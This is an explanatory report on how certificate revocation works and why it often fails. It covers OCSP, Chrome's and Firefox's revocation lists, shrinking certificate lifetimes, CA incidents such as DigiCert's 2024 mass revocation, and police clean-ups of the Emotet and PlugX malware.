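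Hard-fail would defeat an attacker who blocks the query, but any failure of a CA's server would also block access to its customers' websites. Langley imagined Verisign, then a leading CA, corrupting its database and needing six hours to rebuild it. Large parts of the secure web would be unreachable during that time, and site owners might decide that encryption wasn't worth the risk.

The danger has grown since then, because CAs now rely on a few large delivery networks to answer queries. *Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) found that one company, Akamai, served 62% of all revocation responses. If browsers had used hard-fail, a fault at Akamai could have blocked sites that had no other connection with it. Apple's outage of November 2020 caused a similar problem on a smaller scale on Macs.

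Chrome stopped making online checks for most certificates in 2012.

### Proof supplied by the website

OCSP stapling moves the query from the browser to the website. The site regularly fetches a signed, dated answer from the CA about the site's certificate and sends ("staples") it to each browser that connects. The browser can verify the CA's signature, so it can trust the answer even though it came through the site. The visitor doesn't have to wait for a separate query, and the CA doesn't learn who is visiting.

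Website operators were slow to adopt stapling. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) cites an earlier measurement in which servers that supported stapling supplied only 3% of certificates. Busy sites seem to have adopted it more often, since Schanck found that Firefox settled 28% of its revocation checks with stapled answers when its newer system was turned off.

Stapling would not have stopped a thief even if every site had used it, because it is voluntary. A thief impersonating a site can leave out the stapled answer and then block the query that the browser falls back on.

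Engineers addressed this in 2015 with Must-Staple, a marker inside the certificate that requires browsers to refuse the certificate unless a recent revocation answer comes with it. The thief can't remove the marker without invalidating the CA's signature. Sites that choose Must-Staple effectively get hard-fail, with some protection against outages because they can keep using their latest answer for several days.

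Firefox supported Must-Staple, but Chrome and Safari did not. Ristić suggests that poor stapling software in Apache and Nginx, two popular web server programs, may be why. In *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, Aas (2024) wrote for Let's Encrypt that popular servers still stapled in ways that risked serious downtime. Scott Helme, a security researcher, pointed out that site owners also had good reason to be cautious, because their sites would have depended on a server they did not control.

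### Chrome's short list

Chrome replaced online checks with a blocklist called the CRLSet. Google collects revocations from CAs' lists, selects some of them, and sends the result to every copy of Chrome through the browser's update system.

A pushed list is harder for an attacker to defeat than an online check. Instead of blocking a query only during the attack, the attacker has to block every update from the moment of revocation, which is difficult on a laptop that moves between networks.

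Google designed the CRLSet for emergencies, such as a break-in at a CA, and Langley never presented it as complete. He had hoped that CAs would separate important revocations from routine ones, such as when a site replaces its certificate with no suspicion of theft, but most didn't. By August 2025, according to Mozilla, the list held about 35,000 of some 4 million revocations, or roughly 1%. Chrome received the list daily, and it was about 600 kilobytes.

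That 1% probably understates the protection. In 2024 Chrome's developers began adding certificates to the CRLSet that CAs had revoked because someone might have the key, and said Chrome should block these within 24 to 48 hours. On 16 October 2024, the CRLSet contained 28,669 certificates, and Schanck found 28,575 certificates that CAs had marked as revoked for a compromised key. The counts are consistent with Google including most of the marked certificates, but they don't prove that these were the same certificates.

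Mozilla says that CAs give no reason for about half of all revocations, and that some of these are probably security problems that the certificate's owner preferred not to disclose. A browser that uses the stated reason to decide which revoked certificates to block will miss those.

Langley considered sending browsers every revocation. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), he gathered 4.2 million revocations and estimated that they would take up 39 MB. He expected the number to reach about 35 million within five years, or 300 MB, and doubted that sending so much data was the best use of people's phones and connections. He mentioned that a more compact data structure might help.

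### How Firefox fits every revocation into a few megabytes

*CRLite* (Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, 2017) proposed such a structure. Mozilla soon built a version, and its *Introducing CRLite* (2020) reported that it could reduce 300 MB of revocation data to 1 MB. But the web kept growing, and by mid-2024 anyone who turned CRLite on was downloading about 26 MB every ten days. Mozilla had never made it the default. Schanck, a Mozilla engineer, redesigned CRLite and reduced its size by more than half.

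CRLite saves space by storing long strings of bits (ones and zeros) instead of the certificates' serial numbers. The browser uses these strings to determine whether a certificate is revoked. It computes a hash of the certificate's serial number and its issuer's key, and the hash determines which positions in a string to check. Mozilla chooses the bits so that, for every revoked certificate, the bits in those positions add up to an even number.

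For a good certificate, the sum is even about half the time, by chance. Each additional string halves the number of good certificates that pass, so after k strings only about 1 in 2ᵏ still passes. Mozilla then needs one more string to separate the revoked certificates from the good ones that passed by chance. It chooses the bits of this last string so that the sum is even for the revoked certificates and odd for those good ones.

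Suppose there are 1,000 certificates and 10 of them are revoked. With six strings, about 15 of the 990 good certificates (1 in 64) pass by chance. Each of the six strings needs roughly one bit for every revoked certificate, or 60 bits in all. The last string needs one bit for each of the 25 remaining certificates, the 10 revoked and the 15 good ones that passed. The total is about 85 bits, compared with 144 bits for a single serial number from Let's Encrypt.

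In general, with n certificates of which r are revoked, the number of bits is about

rk + r + (n − r)/2ᵏ.

On 31 October 2024 Mozilla counted 903 million valid certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones. The best k is again 6, and the formula gives about 9.4 MB. Mozilla's actual file was 7.0 MB, because Schanck divided the certificates by issuer and encoded each group separately. Some CAs revoke a much larger share of their certificates than others, and a group with no revocations takes up almost no space.

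The last string works only if Mozilla can find every good certificate that passes the earlier ones by accident, so Mozilla needs a complete list of certificates. That list comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which CAs record the certificates they issue, which was not widely used until 2018. The sum would be meaningless for a certificate missing from the logs, so Firefox first checks whether the file covers that certificate.

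Firefox downloads a full file of about 4 MB every 45 days and small updates every 12 hours in between, for an average of 300 kB a day. That is half the size of Chrome's daily list, even though Firefox's data includes every revocation of a logged certificate. The number of revocations changes as certificates expire, and a mass revocation can make the file much larger.

Schanck found that CRLite handled about 93% of revocation checks in Firefox Nightly, the test version of the browser. Another 5% were for certificates that the file did not cover, probably a mix of very new ones and ones from private CAs, and 2% came from users who had not downloaded a file. Firefox also set up secure connections faster because it no longer had to wait for OCSP. The median time fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds as the share of checks that used CRLite rose from zero to 80%.

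Mozilla turned on CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137, which *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking* (Ristić, 2025) dates to 1 April 2025. Mozilla planned for Firefox 142 to stop sending OCSP queries about ordinary website certificates. Helme expected CRLite to suit desktops and powerful phones but not most other equipment that connects to websites.

### A test in April 2026

Mozilla's *Fast, private and secure (pick three)* says that other browsers store only a small fraction of revocations. A small test by APNIC raises doubts about Firefox too. On 21 April 2026, the tester obtained a certificate from Let's Encrypt for a test site, revoked it a few hours later and confirmed that it was on Let's Encrypt's revocation list. After 48 hours, Firefox, Chrome and Safari still opened the site without a warning.

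Chrome's result is not surprising, because nobody had stolen the key and Google had no reason to pick out this certificate. APNIC lists Safari as using OCSP, which Let's Encrypt no longer offers. Firefox's result is harder to explain. Its file leaves out certificates from roughly the last day, because logs may take up to 24 hours to publish a new entry, and the next update can take another 12 hours. Both delays should have ended within the 48 hours.

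APNIC attributed the failure to browsers storing only selected revocations, which contradicts Mozilla's description of CRLite. This case shows that a certificate can be on the CA's list for two days while none of these browsers acts on it. It can't show how often Firefox misses a revocation, because it involved only one certificate, which was just hours old when its owner revoked it.

### Let's Encrypt turns off OCSP

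Let's Encrypt closed its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only as lists. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) lists privacy first among the reasons. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep records of who asked about which site, but it might have kept some by accident, and a government could have forced it to collect them.

The other reason was cost and complexity. At its peak earlier that year, the service received about 340 billion requests a month. Akamai donated the network that answered most of them, but some 15,000 requests a second still reached Let's Encrypt's own servers. This was a heavy burden for a non-profit, particularly as Chrome did not use the answers and the browsers that did would still connect if no answer came.

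Industry rules required CAs to run OCSP until March 2024, when a change made OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory. Other CAs are following Let's Encrypt in dropping OCSP, though not always on schedule. Google Trust Services postponed its removal of OCSP to 1 May 2026 because some users needed more time to stop depending on it (*October 2025*, 2025).

The closure also shows how useful expiry is for withdrawing something. In May 2025 Let's Encrypt stopped putting the address of its OCSP server in new certificates, then waited for the older ones to expire, which took 90 days at most. By the time it turned off the server, no valid certificate still pointed there, and Let's Encrypt had done this without having to recall any. If the certificates had lasted 398 days, the wait would have been more than a year.

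### Expiry as a recall that needs no message

Langley preferred to avoid revocation altogether. In 2011 he proposed that certificates should be valid for only a few days and that websites should fetch new ones automatically. To revoke a certificate, he wrote, "just stop renewing it". Browsers already check the expiry date of every certificate against their own clocks, so an attacker can't defeat the check by blocking a query or holding back an update.

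The exposure after a theft then depends on how much of the certificate's life is left. If a thief takes the key at a random moment and the site replaces its certificate on the last possible day, the exposure averages half the certificate's lifetime and is at worst the full lifetime. Sites with automatic renewal usually replace a certificate after about two-thirds of its life, so the one in use has at least about a third of its life left, and the average exposure rises to two-thirds of the lifetime. The table shows both averages for the old limit on certificate lifetimes, the limits now being phased in, and the six-day certificates that Let's Encrypt offers.

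| Lifetime | Status | Average exposure if replaced on the last day | Average exposure if replaced at two-thirds | Worst case |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 398 days | Limit until March 2026 | 199 days | 265 days | 398 days |
| 200 days | Limit since 15 March 2026 | 100 days | 133 days | 200 days |
| 100 days | Limit from 15 March 2027 | 50 days | 67 days | 100 days |
| 47 days | Limit from 15 March 2029 | 23.5 days | 31 days | 47 days |
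| 160 hours | Optional | 3.3 days | 4.4 days | 6.7 days |

The six-day certificate works about as well as OCSP could have under hard-fail, since a browser could reuse a saved OCSP response for about seven days. It also requires no queries.

These figures assume that the site creates a new key each time it renews. Certificates are public, so if the site keeps the same key, a thief who has it can download the new certificate and keep impersonating the site. Expiry then can't help until someone discovers the theft. With a new key at every renewal, a stolen key becomes useless when its certificate expires, even if nobody notices the theft, which no form of revocation can achieve. But short lifetimes don't stop a thief who still controls the site from obtaining new certificates.

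APNIC doubts that the planned limits are short enough to matter. It argues that attackers now work in minutes or hours, so 45 days is little better than 90, and even seven days may be little better than 45. That is right about an attacker who uses a stolen key within hours, but less persuasive about stolen keys that are used for months, or certificates that become outdated without any theft. For example, when a domain changes hands, the previous owner may still hold a valid certificate for it.

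### The schedule, and how many sites have moved

The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree the rules for certificates, set the new limits. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that Apple proposed them and that 25 CAs voted in favour, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted in favour as browser makers.

The ballot gives several reasons for shorter lifetimes, including fewer out-of-date certificates and faster replacement of weak cryptography. It points out that a revocation has no effect until several parties act, which they often do late or not at all. By contrast, it describes expiry dates and browsers' enforcement of them as "incredibly reliable".

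Wilson (2024), in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*, explained that he had raised the limit on certificate lifetimes from 45 to 47 days so that CAs could issue 45-day certificates without coming too close to it. Sites could then renew every 30 days.

In July 2026, a further proposal from CA/Browser Forum (2026) confirmed that the 200-day stage was in force. This stage mainly affects sites that buy longer certificates, because Let's Encrypt has never issued any for more than 90 days. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated that month, states that the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days. Let's Encrypt plans to reduce its maximum to 45 days by February 2028.

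Let's Encrypt has offered six-day certificates to everyone since January 2026, but only on request. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, wrote that Let's Encrypt had no plan to make them the default, because not every site has fully automated its renewals or is comfortable with so short a lifetime. Google's CA will issue certificates valid for a single day. Lifetimes short enough to match a working revocation system are therefore already available, but few sites seem to use them.

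### When renewal fails

Expiry shares hard-fail's main weakness, because a breakdown in renewal also takes down good sites, but more slowly. Under hard-fail, browsers could block sites within minutes of an OCSP server breaking down, whereas a CA whose certificates last several days can be down for hours without anyone noticing.

Shorter lifetimes leave less time to fix a failed renewal. Ristić (2026), in *Let's Encrypt's Six-Day Certificates Generally Available*, calculated that a site has about 30 chances to renew a 90-day certificate if it checks daily and starts renewing 30 days before expiry. With a six-day certificate, it has about three. A fault on a Friday evening could take the site down before Monday, so someone has to be available to fix it over the weekend. Browsers may also reject a valid certificate if the visitor's clock is wrong, though Ristić had heard no complaints about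 this for a couple of years.

Small organisations may find automation hardest. TWCA, a Taiwanese CA that abstained in the vote, warned that some sites might give up encryption if they couldn't automate. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA's statement calling the step from 100 days to 47 "too drastic". The worry makes sense because browsers interrupt visitors to a site with an expired certificate but show only a mild warning on a site with no encryption.

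If a signing certificate is allowed to expire by mistake, software that depends on it can stop working. On 4 May 2019 this happened to an intermediate certificate that Mozilla used to sign nearly all Firefox add-ons. Firefox rechecked add-ons about once a day, so over the following hours it turned off add-ons, including ad blockers and password managers, for one user after another. Tor Browser, an anonymous browser based on Firefox, lost NoScript, the add-on that protects its users from malicious scripts.

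The add-ons stopped working within about a day on every affected browser that was running, although nobody had decided to recall them. The fix took longer because Mozilla had to send a replacement certificate to each copy of Firefox. It began sending them the same day, through a system it normally used for experiments. People who had turned that system off, often for privacy, had to turn it back on or wait for a new version of Firefox.

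In January 2026 Logitech let a certificate for its Mac software expire. Logi Options+ and G HUB, two apps that control its mice and keyboards, no longer started, and users lost their custom buttons and settings. The apps' built-in updaters also failed, so Logitech could not send out the fix automatically. Users had to download and install a new version from its website themselves.

In both cases the maker was still in business and wanted its software to run. A maker that relies on expiry as a safety measure needs a way to send renewals that doesn't depend on the expired software, and Logitech didn't have one.

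### Why most signed programs don't expire

A website proves during each connection that it holds its key, so its certificate has to be valid each time. A developer signs a program only once, and most programs keep working after their certificates expire because a trusted timestamp shows that the developer signed them before then.

The Firefox add-ons had no such protection, because Firefox compared the certificate's expiry date with the current date. Logitech's failure had a different cause. macOS doesn't normally block a timestamped app when its developer's certificate expires, but Logitech said its software also used the certificate to secure communication between its components and couldn't start without that communication.

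A maker can therefore set a program to expire, but only by building the deadline into the program or into whatever checks it. Owners who can change the clock or remove the check can still keep the program running.

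## Why certificate authorities revoke late

A certificate authority (CA) can revoke certificates quickly once it has decided to. In July 2024, DigiCert could have revoked 83,267 website certificates in about an hour and a half, but it took five days because many customers weren't ready and one had obtained a court order. CRLite and other faster ways of telling browsers about revocations can't shorten a delay that occurs before the CA revokes the certificates.

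### The deadlines and who enforces them

The deadlines for website certificates are in CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026). They depend on the reason for revocation, and the main ones are:

| Reason | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The certificate's owner asks for revocation or never authorised the certificate | 24 hours |
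| Someone else has the private key or can easily work it out | 24 hours |
| The CA can't rely on its check that the applicant controlled the domain | 24 hours |
| The owner has misused the certificate or lost the right to the domain | 5 days |
| The certificate contains wrong information | 5 days |
| The certificate breaks industry rules or the CA's own published policy | 5 days |

Before the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018), CAs had to revoke a certificate within 24 hours for any of the 15 reasons then listed. The ballot gave them more time where there was no immediate threat. CAs don't have to revoke certificates that last a week or less, since these soon expire anyway. The deadlines also don't cover certificates for signing apps, so OpenAI could give its Mac users about 30 days.

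The forum writes the rules, but only browser makers can punish a CA for breaking them, because each decides which CAs its software trusts. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust, a large CA, after what it called a pattern of compliance failures. Many of these were late revocations, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024). Losing a browser's trust can end a CA's business in website certificates, so browser makers seldom impose that penalty. A CA that misses one deadline usually has to publish an incident report and answer questions about it.

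### DigiCert's missing underscore

Before issuing a certificate, a CA has to check that the applicant controls the domain. In one method, DigiCert gave the customer a random string and asked them to create a subdomain with that name. Industry rules required the name to start with an underscore, but one part of DigiCert's redesigned system neither added the underscore nor checked for it. In *DigiCert*, the company's incident report, Rowley traced the problem to that redesign, which began in 2019.

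DigiCert told the public that the underscore kept the random string from matching a real subdomain by chance, and that the odds of such a match were negligible. A commenter on the incident report pointed out that the real danger was to services that let anyone create a subdomain of the service's own domain but reserve names that begin with an underscore. Without the underscore, a stranger could have registered DigiCert's random string as a subdomain and obtained a certificate for the whole service. The flaw was therefore dangerous for those services' domains, though probably harmless for most of the 6,807 customers affected.

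DigiCert missed several warnings. An employee of GlobalSign, another CA, asked about the method on 4 June 2024, and a researcher wrote to DigiCert's support team on 3 July. DigiCert repeatedly asked the researcher for the serial number of a faulty certificate instead of examining its code. By then its engineers had accidentally fixed the flaw while simplifying the system, but the old certificates were still in use. DigiCert did not review the code until 27 July. Jeremy Rowley, who led the compliance team, took the blame in the report and announced his resignation.

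DigiCert emailed customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July that it would revoke their certificates within 24 hours. It counted the 24 hours from when it had a list of the affected certificates. Critics replied that it should have counted from when it learned of the problem. DigiCert had published a preliminary report 20 hours before the email, so by the critics' count customers had only a few hours left, if any.

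### The court order and the extension

One customer, Alegeus Technologies, runs websites where people manage their health benefits. On 30 July it sued DigiCert in Utah for breach of contract, heise online's *DigiCert* reported. Alegeus also asked for a temporary restraining order, which a court can issue before hearing from the other side.

CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to CAs and browser makers, summarises Alegeus's arguments. Alegeus said revocation would cut people off from their healthcare accounts and expose it to penalties and lawsuits. It argued that millions of people would suffer for DigiCert's mistake, while a seven-day delay would hurt nobody.

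The court granted the order about 20 hours after DigiCert's email, without hearing from DigiCert. The order barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates for seven days or until a hearing, whichever came first. According to the presentation, the court had not seen all the contract documents. Industry rules require customers to accept that a CA may revoke immediately, and DigiCert's terms allowed it to do so without notice.

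DigiCert did not contest the order. It helped Alegeus replace its certificates, and on 2 August the two companies jointly asked the court to lift the ban. The court did so the next day. DigiCert's lawyers later gave conflicting accounts of whether the company had revoked Alegeus's old certificates before or after the court lifted the ban.

The order covered only Alegeus, but 51 minutes after receiving it, DigiCert gave every customer up to 120 hours. In *DigiCert*, a second report about the missed deadline, Rowley (2024) explains that the company had spent much of the previous night and morning discussing critical services with browser makers. It had told them that some customers in healthcare, telecommunications and cloud computing couldn't replace their certificates in time without serious interruptions.

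DigiCert first meant to reserve the extra time for such customers. But after it allowed one delay, many other customers claimed exceptional circumstances, and by 1 August its staff couldn't keep up with the requests. It then gave everyone who hadn't yet replaced their certificates until 3 August. It revoked the last of the 83,267 certificates at about 19:30 UTC that day.

The company later said that most customers probably would not have qualified for an exception, and that the main reason they gave was "not enough time". Some had mistaken the warning email for a scam. Most replaced certificates by hand, and even some with automated systems couldn't finish in 24 hours.

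| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---:|
| From GlobalSign's question to the code review | 53 days |
| From the review's findings to the email to customers | 43 hours |
| From the email to the last revocation | 117 hours |
| Processing time DigiCert said it needed for the revocations | 1.5 hours |

The public argument was mostly about the third stage, in which DigiCert was about four days late. DigiCert had already lost more than seven weeks because it didn't follow up the first question. Slow discovery may also explain part of the 171-day average delay in revoking code-signing certificates.

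The court order worried the industry because other customers could sue as Alegeus had. A representative of Sectigo, a rival CA, urged DigiCert to make such lawsuits a breach of contract and to stop issuing certificates to customers who brought them. DigiCert replied that it didn't think it could restrict people's right to use the courts, and that refusing those customers certificates would go against Mozilla's policy. One commenter suggested that CAs revoke first and tell customers afterwards. That would leave no time for a lawsuit, but it would also disrupt customers who could have replaced their certificates with a day's warning.

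### What Let's Encrypt left in place in 2020

Let's Encrypt had faced a much larger revocation four years earlier. A domain's owner can publish a CAA record, which lists the CAs allowed to issue certificates for the domain. On 29 February 2020 Let's Encrypt found a bug in how it rechecked these records. If a certificate covered ten domain names, for example, the software could check one name ten times instead of each name once. The bug affected 3,048,289 certificates, about 2.6% of those then valid.

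The industry deadline was 5 March. Let's Encrypt warned customers on 3 March, and they replaced more than 1.7 million certificates in less than two days. Let's Encrypt revoked those and 445 others, which it treated as urgent because the domains' CAA records forbade it from issuing certificates. These revocations account for 773,000 of the just over one million revoked certificates in *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021).

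Let's Encrypt left more than a million other affected certificates in place past the deadline. It argued that revoking them would break many websites and alarm their visitors, which would be worse for the internet than waiting. It also pointed out that its certificates lasted only 90 days, so the remaining ones would soon expire.

The argument is fairly convincing because Let's Encrypt had identified the certificates most likely to have gone to someone the domain's owner had not approved. It did this by rechecking the CAA records, although a record might have changed since the certificate was issued. DigiCert could not narrow its list in 2024 because its system had not stored whether each customer used an underscore, so it had to revoke every certificate that might be affected.

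### Heartbleed and the owners who did nothing

After researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw on 7 April 2014, the decision to revoke certificates lay mostly with website owners. The flaw could leak a server's private key without leaving a trace, so CAs usually had no proof of theft that would require them to revoke within 24 hours. The owner of every vulnerable server had good reason to fix the software, get a certificate with a new key and have the old certificate revoked.

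In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), Liang Zhang and colleagues treated the Heartbleed disclosure as a natural experiment, because it gave a very large number of certificate owners the same reason to act on the same day. They tracked the certificates used by the million most popular websites to measure how many owners did. Three weeks after the disclosure, owners had replaced fewer than 27% of the vulnerable certificates, and fewer than 13% had been revoked. Revocations dropped sharply at weekends, even just after the announcement, which suggests the work depended on people being in the office.

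Zakir Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, found an even weaker response. Only about 10% of the vulnerable sites they studied replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the same private key, so the new certificate didn't protect them. Their figure may be lower because they began scanning two days after disclosure, when the quickest owners had already repaired their servers and no longer counted as vulnerable.

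### How fast CAs act against fraud

CAs revoke certificates much faster when no honest customer needs them. *Revocation Speedrun* (2023) measured what happens after someone fraudulently obtains a certificate for a website. The researchers timed how long it took to spot a new certificate in the public Certificate Transparency logs and how long popular CAs took to revoke one after a report. They then tested whether browsers rejected revoked certificates, both on virtual machines and among real users. They ran live measurements in 2022 and 2023.

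Detection and revocation together took 6.5 hours on average. Site owners can expect that speed only if they monitor the logs, since a deceived CA may otherwise have no reason to suspect the certificate.

The last step mostly failed because about 83% of the browsers and other clients observed ignored revocation entirely. Of those that did check, 35% would accept a revoked certificate if the attacker stapled an old OCSP response to it. That leaves about 11% of clients that would have resisted this attack, and all the browsers tested still used soft-fail. With most CAs, an old response could stay valid for up to seven days, about 25 times as long as detection and revocation took together.

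### Does a harmless defect justify an outage?

The case for strict deadlines is that everyone knows about them in advance. If a hospital can't replace a certificate within a day when the problem is a paperwork error, it couldn't do so after a key was stolen either. Exceptions let such customers avoid preparing and give others less reason to prepare. DigiCert's experience supports this, since its first exception led to a large number of requests for more.

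Browser makers are not always as strict as their rules. Chrome's staff told DigiCert that they had no authority to grant exceptions and worried about late revocation becoming routine. But they said that this delay alone did not warrant punishment and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. They agreed that its customers faced real difficulties, with major consequences for critical infrastructure.

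CAs and their customers object that the rules can require an outage even when a defect threatens nobody. *Compliance Update* (2026) makes this complaint about SSL.com's mass revocation on 3 April 2026. A supplier's software had not checked domains in exactly the way the rules required, but SSL.com said the checks had succeeded and there was no security problem.

In 2025, Microsoft PKI Services, the part of Microsoft that issues website certificates, had to deal with a copying error in its policy document. The document stated that its certificates lacked a technical setting that they had always had. The certificates worked as intended, but 100.3 million of them contradicted the policy, and 75.4 million of those had not yet expired. Under the rules, Microsoft had five days to revoke them, which one commenter compared to recalling washing machines over a typo in the manual.

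Microsoft missed the deadline. It said that revoking all the certificates at once would create revocation lists of more than 600 MB, which some software couldn't process. It decided to revoke them in weekly batches between 28 May and 15 November. By late August it had revoked 7.6 million, and another 36.9 million had expired first.

However, Microsoft had known for years that its revocation lists could grow too large and had not yet split them into smaller ones. It also reported that more than 90% of the unexpired certificates were no longer in use. A strict deadline exposed the problem with the lists, which would have mattered far more if many keys had been stolen.

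At a meeting described in Mozilla's *Results of 2025 Roundtable Discussion* (2025), participants complained that small errors in a CA's policy could force a mass revocation even if its certificates met every industry rule. They spoke of a "perverse incentive", presumably because a CA can reduce this risk by promising less in its policy.

The CAs are right that some of these revocations protect nobody. But DigiCert's public explanation of its flaw understated the danger, and a CA under pressure from customers has a motive to call a defect harmless. If the rules allow exceptions, someone other than the CA should judge the risk. Claims about outages need checking too, as DigiCert never worked out how many customers ran services that really couldn't meet the deadline.

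### Planning for mass revocation

Mozilla first considered regulating delays more closely. In *Proposal for an Interim Policy to Address Delayed Revocation*, Wilson (2024) suggested that a CA could delay only after a customer explicitly requested it and gave the necessary information. Mozilla later dropped its ideas of tracking the domains involved and collecting formal statements from customers, and Wilson presented a new draft focused on preparation.

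Mozilla's resulting policy, *MRSP 3.0*, took effect on 15 March 2025 (Mozilla, 2025). It requires CAs to oblige customers, by contract, to cooperate with revocation deadlines. It also gave CAs until 1 September 2025 to have a plan for revoking large numbers of certificates. CAs that issue website certificates must also have an outside assessor review how they maintain and test the plan.

The CA/Browser Forum adopted a similar rule for the wider industry through *Ballot SC-089* (2025), which passed with 29 CAs in favour, none against and one abstention, from Entrust. Since 1 December 2025, CAs have had to declare that they have a mass revocation plan covering when to activate it, who does what and how to contact customers. They must test the plan every year. According to *Mass Revocation Plans*, they can keep it private but must show it to their auditors if asked.

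The most realistic test would be to revoke some working certificates and see how customers cope. When Mozilla's community discussed random revocations, one CA objected that its contracts did not allow it to revoke a customer's certificate just for practice. Let's Encrypt (2026) ran its annual drill on a separate test system instead. It pretended to have missed a rule change, stopped issuing test certificates, and prepared to revoke those supposedly affected.

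The drill also used ARI, a feature that lets a CA tell a website's software to renew a certificate early. ARI could solve much of DigiCert's problem with unread emails, but only for sites whose automated renewal software supports ARI. A drill on a test system can't show how many customers would still have to replace certificates by hand.

Real incidents have had mixed results. In October 2025, SHECA, a certificate authority based in Shanghai, missed a revocation deadline in an incident involving 6,920 certificates, and 1,391 were still valid when it filed its report (SHECA, 2025). It said it was strictly following its mass-revocation plan.

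HARICA, a Greek CA that serves many universities, did better in July 2026. Its policy said that from 15 June it would omit a marker from its certificates, as Chrome then planned to require. Chrome postponed the requirement to March 2027, and HARICA kept including the marker but forgot to change the policy. HARICA (2026) reported that 64,949 unexpired certificates therefore violated its own policy.

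HARICA learned of the mismatch at 15:07 on 15 July, began preparing for a mass revocation 23 minutes later and approved the start of its plan just before 18:00. It used ARI to prompt customers' automated systems to renew and issued replacements for most other customers, who then had to install them. On 20 July it revoked 63,525 certificates in 17 minutes, finishing just under two hours before the five-day deadline. The other 1,424 had already expired or been revoked. HARICA's figures don't show how many customers had installed their replacements before the old certificates were revoked.

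Chrome's staff argued that HARICA should have had software to compare its certificates with its policy, and that CAs should build such checks instead of asking for weaker rules. While reading the policy, they also noticed that HARICA had promised to include the address of an OCSP server in every website certificate, but had stopped doing so as it phased out OCSP.

HARICA therefore had to carry out a second mass revocation on 25 July. CESNET, the Czech academic network, warned in *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) that it would include certificates that administrators had just renewed because of the first. The Munich University of Applied Sciences (HM, 2026) quickly changed its certificate system to get replacements from Let's Encrypt and said it would keep that arrangement until HARICA had fully resolved its problems.

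## Copies outside the maker's reach: malware clean-ups and package registries

Google, Apple and Microsoft can recall programs because they built a way to do it into their operating systems. Police have no such channel for removing malware from private computers, but they can sometimes take over the one that the malware's operators use to control it. The registries that distribute shared code to developers can stop offering a package, but they can't delete the copies that developers already have.

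### Emotet, 2021

Emotet spread through spam emails and installed other criminals' malware, including ransomware, on the computers it infected. It regularly fetched updates from its operators' servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, police gained access to some of these servers and found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021. More than 45,000 of them were in the United States.

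Around 26 January 2021, German federal police replaced the copy of Emotet on the servers with a file of their own, and infected computers downloaded it as a routine update. The file cut the criminals off at once but did not uninstall itself until 25 April. Hasherezade and Segura, who analysed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, suggested that the delay gave administrators time to collect evidence and look for other infections.

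The number of computers cleaned is uncertain by a factor of up to 20. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* reported that roughly one million had received the update. But TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* cited a mid-April police statement that "more than 50,000" systems had been redirected to police servers. The police figure may cover only part of the operation.

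The uninstaller removed the settings that started Emotet, but it left behind any other malware that Emotet had installed. In November 2021, criminals used TrickBot, one of the programs Emotet had helped to spread, to install a new version of Emotet and rebuild the network.

The operation was also legally awkward because police had lawful access to servers in their own countries, but their file changed computers in many others. Hasherezade and Segura noted that the US affidavit explicitly said foreign officers, not FBI agents, had replaced the malware. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) mentioned doubts about whether the April removal covered any American computers.

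Efforts to notify victims were patchy. Dutch police set up a website where people could check whether the criminals had their email address, and Germany's cybersecurity agency asked internet providers to warn affected customers.

### PlugX, 2023 to 2025

PlugX lets hackers control a Windows computer remotely. Mustang Panda, a group that the US government links to China, used a version that copies itself onto USB drives and from there onto other computers. Each copy receives commands from a fixed internet address. In September 2023, Sekoia, a French security company, bought that address for $7.

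*Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reported that 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries had contacted Sekoia's server within six months. Between 90,000 and 100,000 did so on a typical day. The daily figure is probably a better guide to the number of active infections, because a home's address can change many times in six months. It is still rough, since a whole office may share one address.

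Sekoia could send commands to these computers because PlugX cannot reliably verify who sent them. Anyone else who had bought the address could have sent harmful commands.

PlugX already had a command to delete itself, which Sekoia could send in a single reply. This cleaned the infected computer but not its USB drives, so an infected drive could reinfect the computer. Sekoia also wrote a program that cleaned any drive plugged in at the time. It was much more intrusive, because it deleted the files PlugX had gathered on the drive and moved the owner's files back to their usual place.

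Neither method could reach an offline computer or an unplugged USB drive. The Hacker News (2024) quoted Sekoia's warning that PlugX could persist on networks with no internet connection, which it was designed to enter by USB drive.

Sekoia let national authorities decide whether to clean infected computers. The Paris prosecutor's office launched a clean-up operation on 18 July 2024, with help from the French gendarmerie and Europol, the EU's police agency. The office planned for ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, to notify French victims individually.

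Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reported that 34 countries asked for records of infections on their networks and 22 were interested in a clean-up, but only ten carried one out. Most of the clean-up used the simpler self-delete command. Sekoia's system sent 59,475 clean-up messages to 5,539 addresses, about 0.2% of the addresses seen in the first six months. Sekoia explained that the participating countries weren't the most heavily infected, and that some had selected only certain networks. The average of 11 messages per address suggests that many addresses covered several computers, or that cleaned computers were being reinfected.

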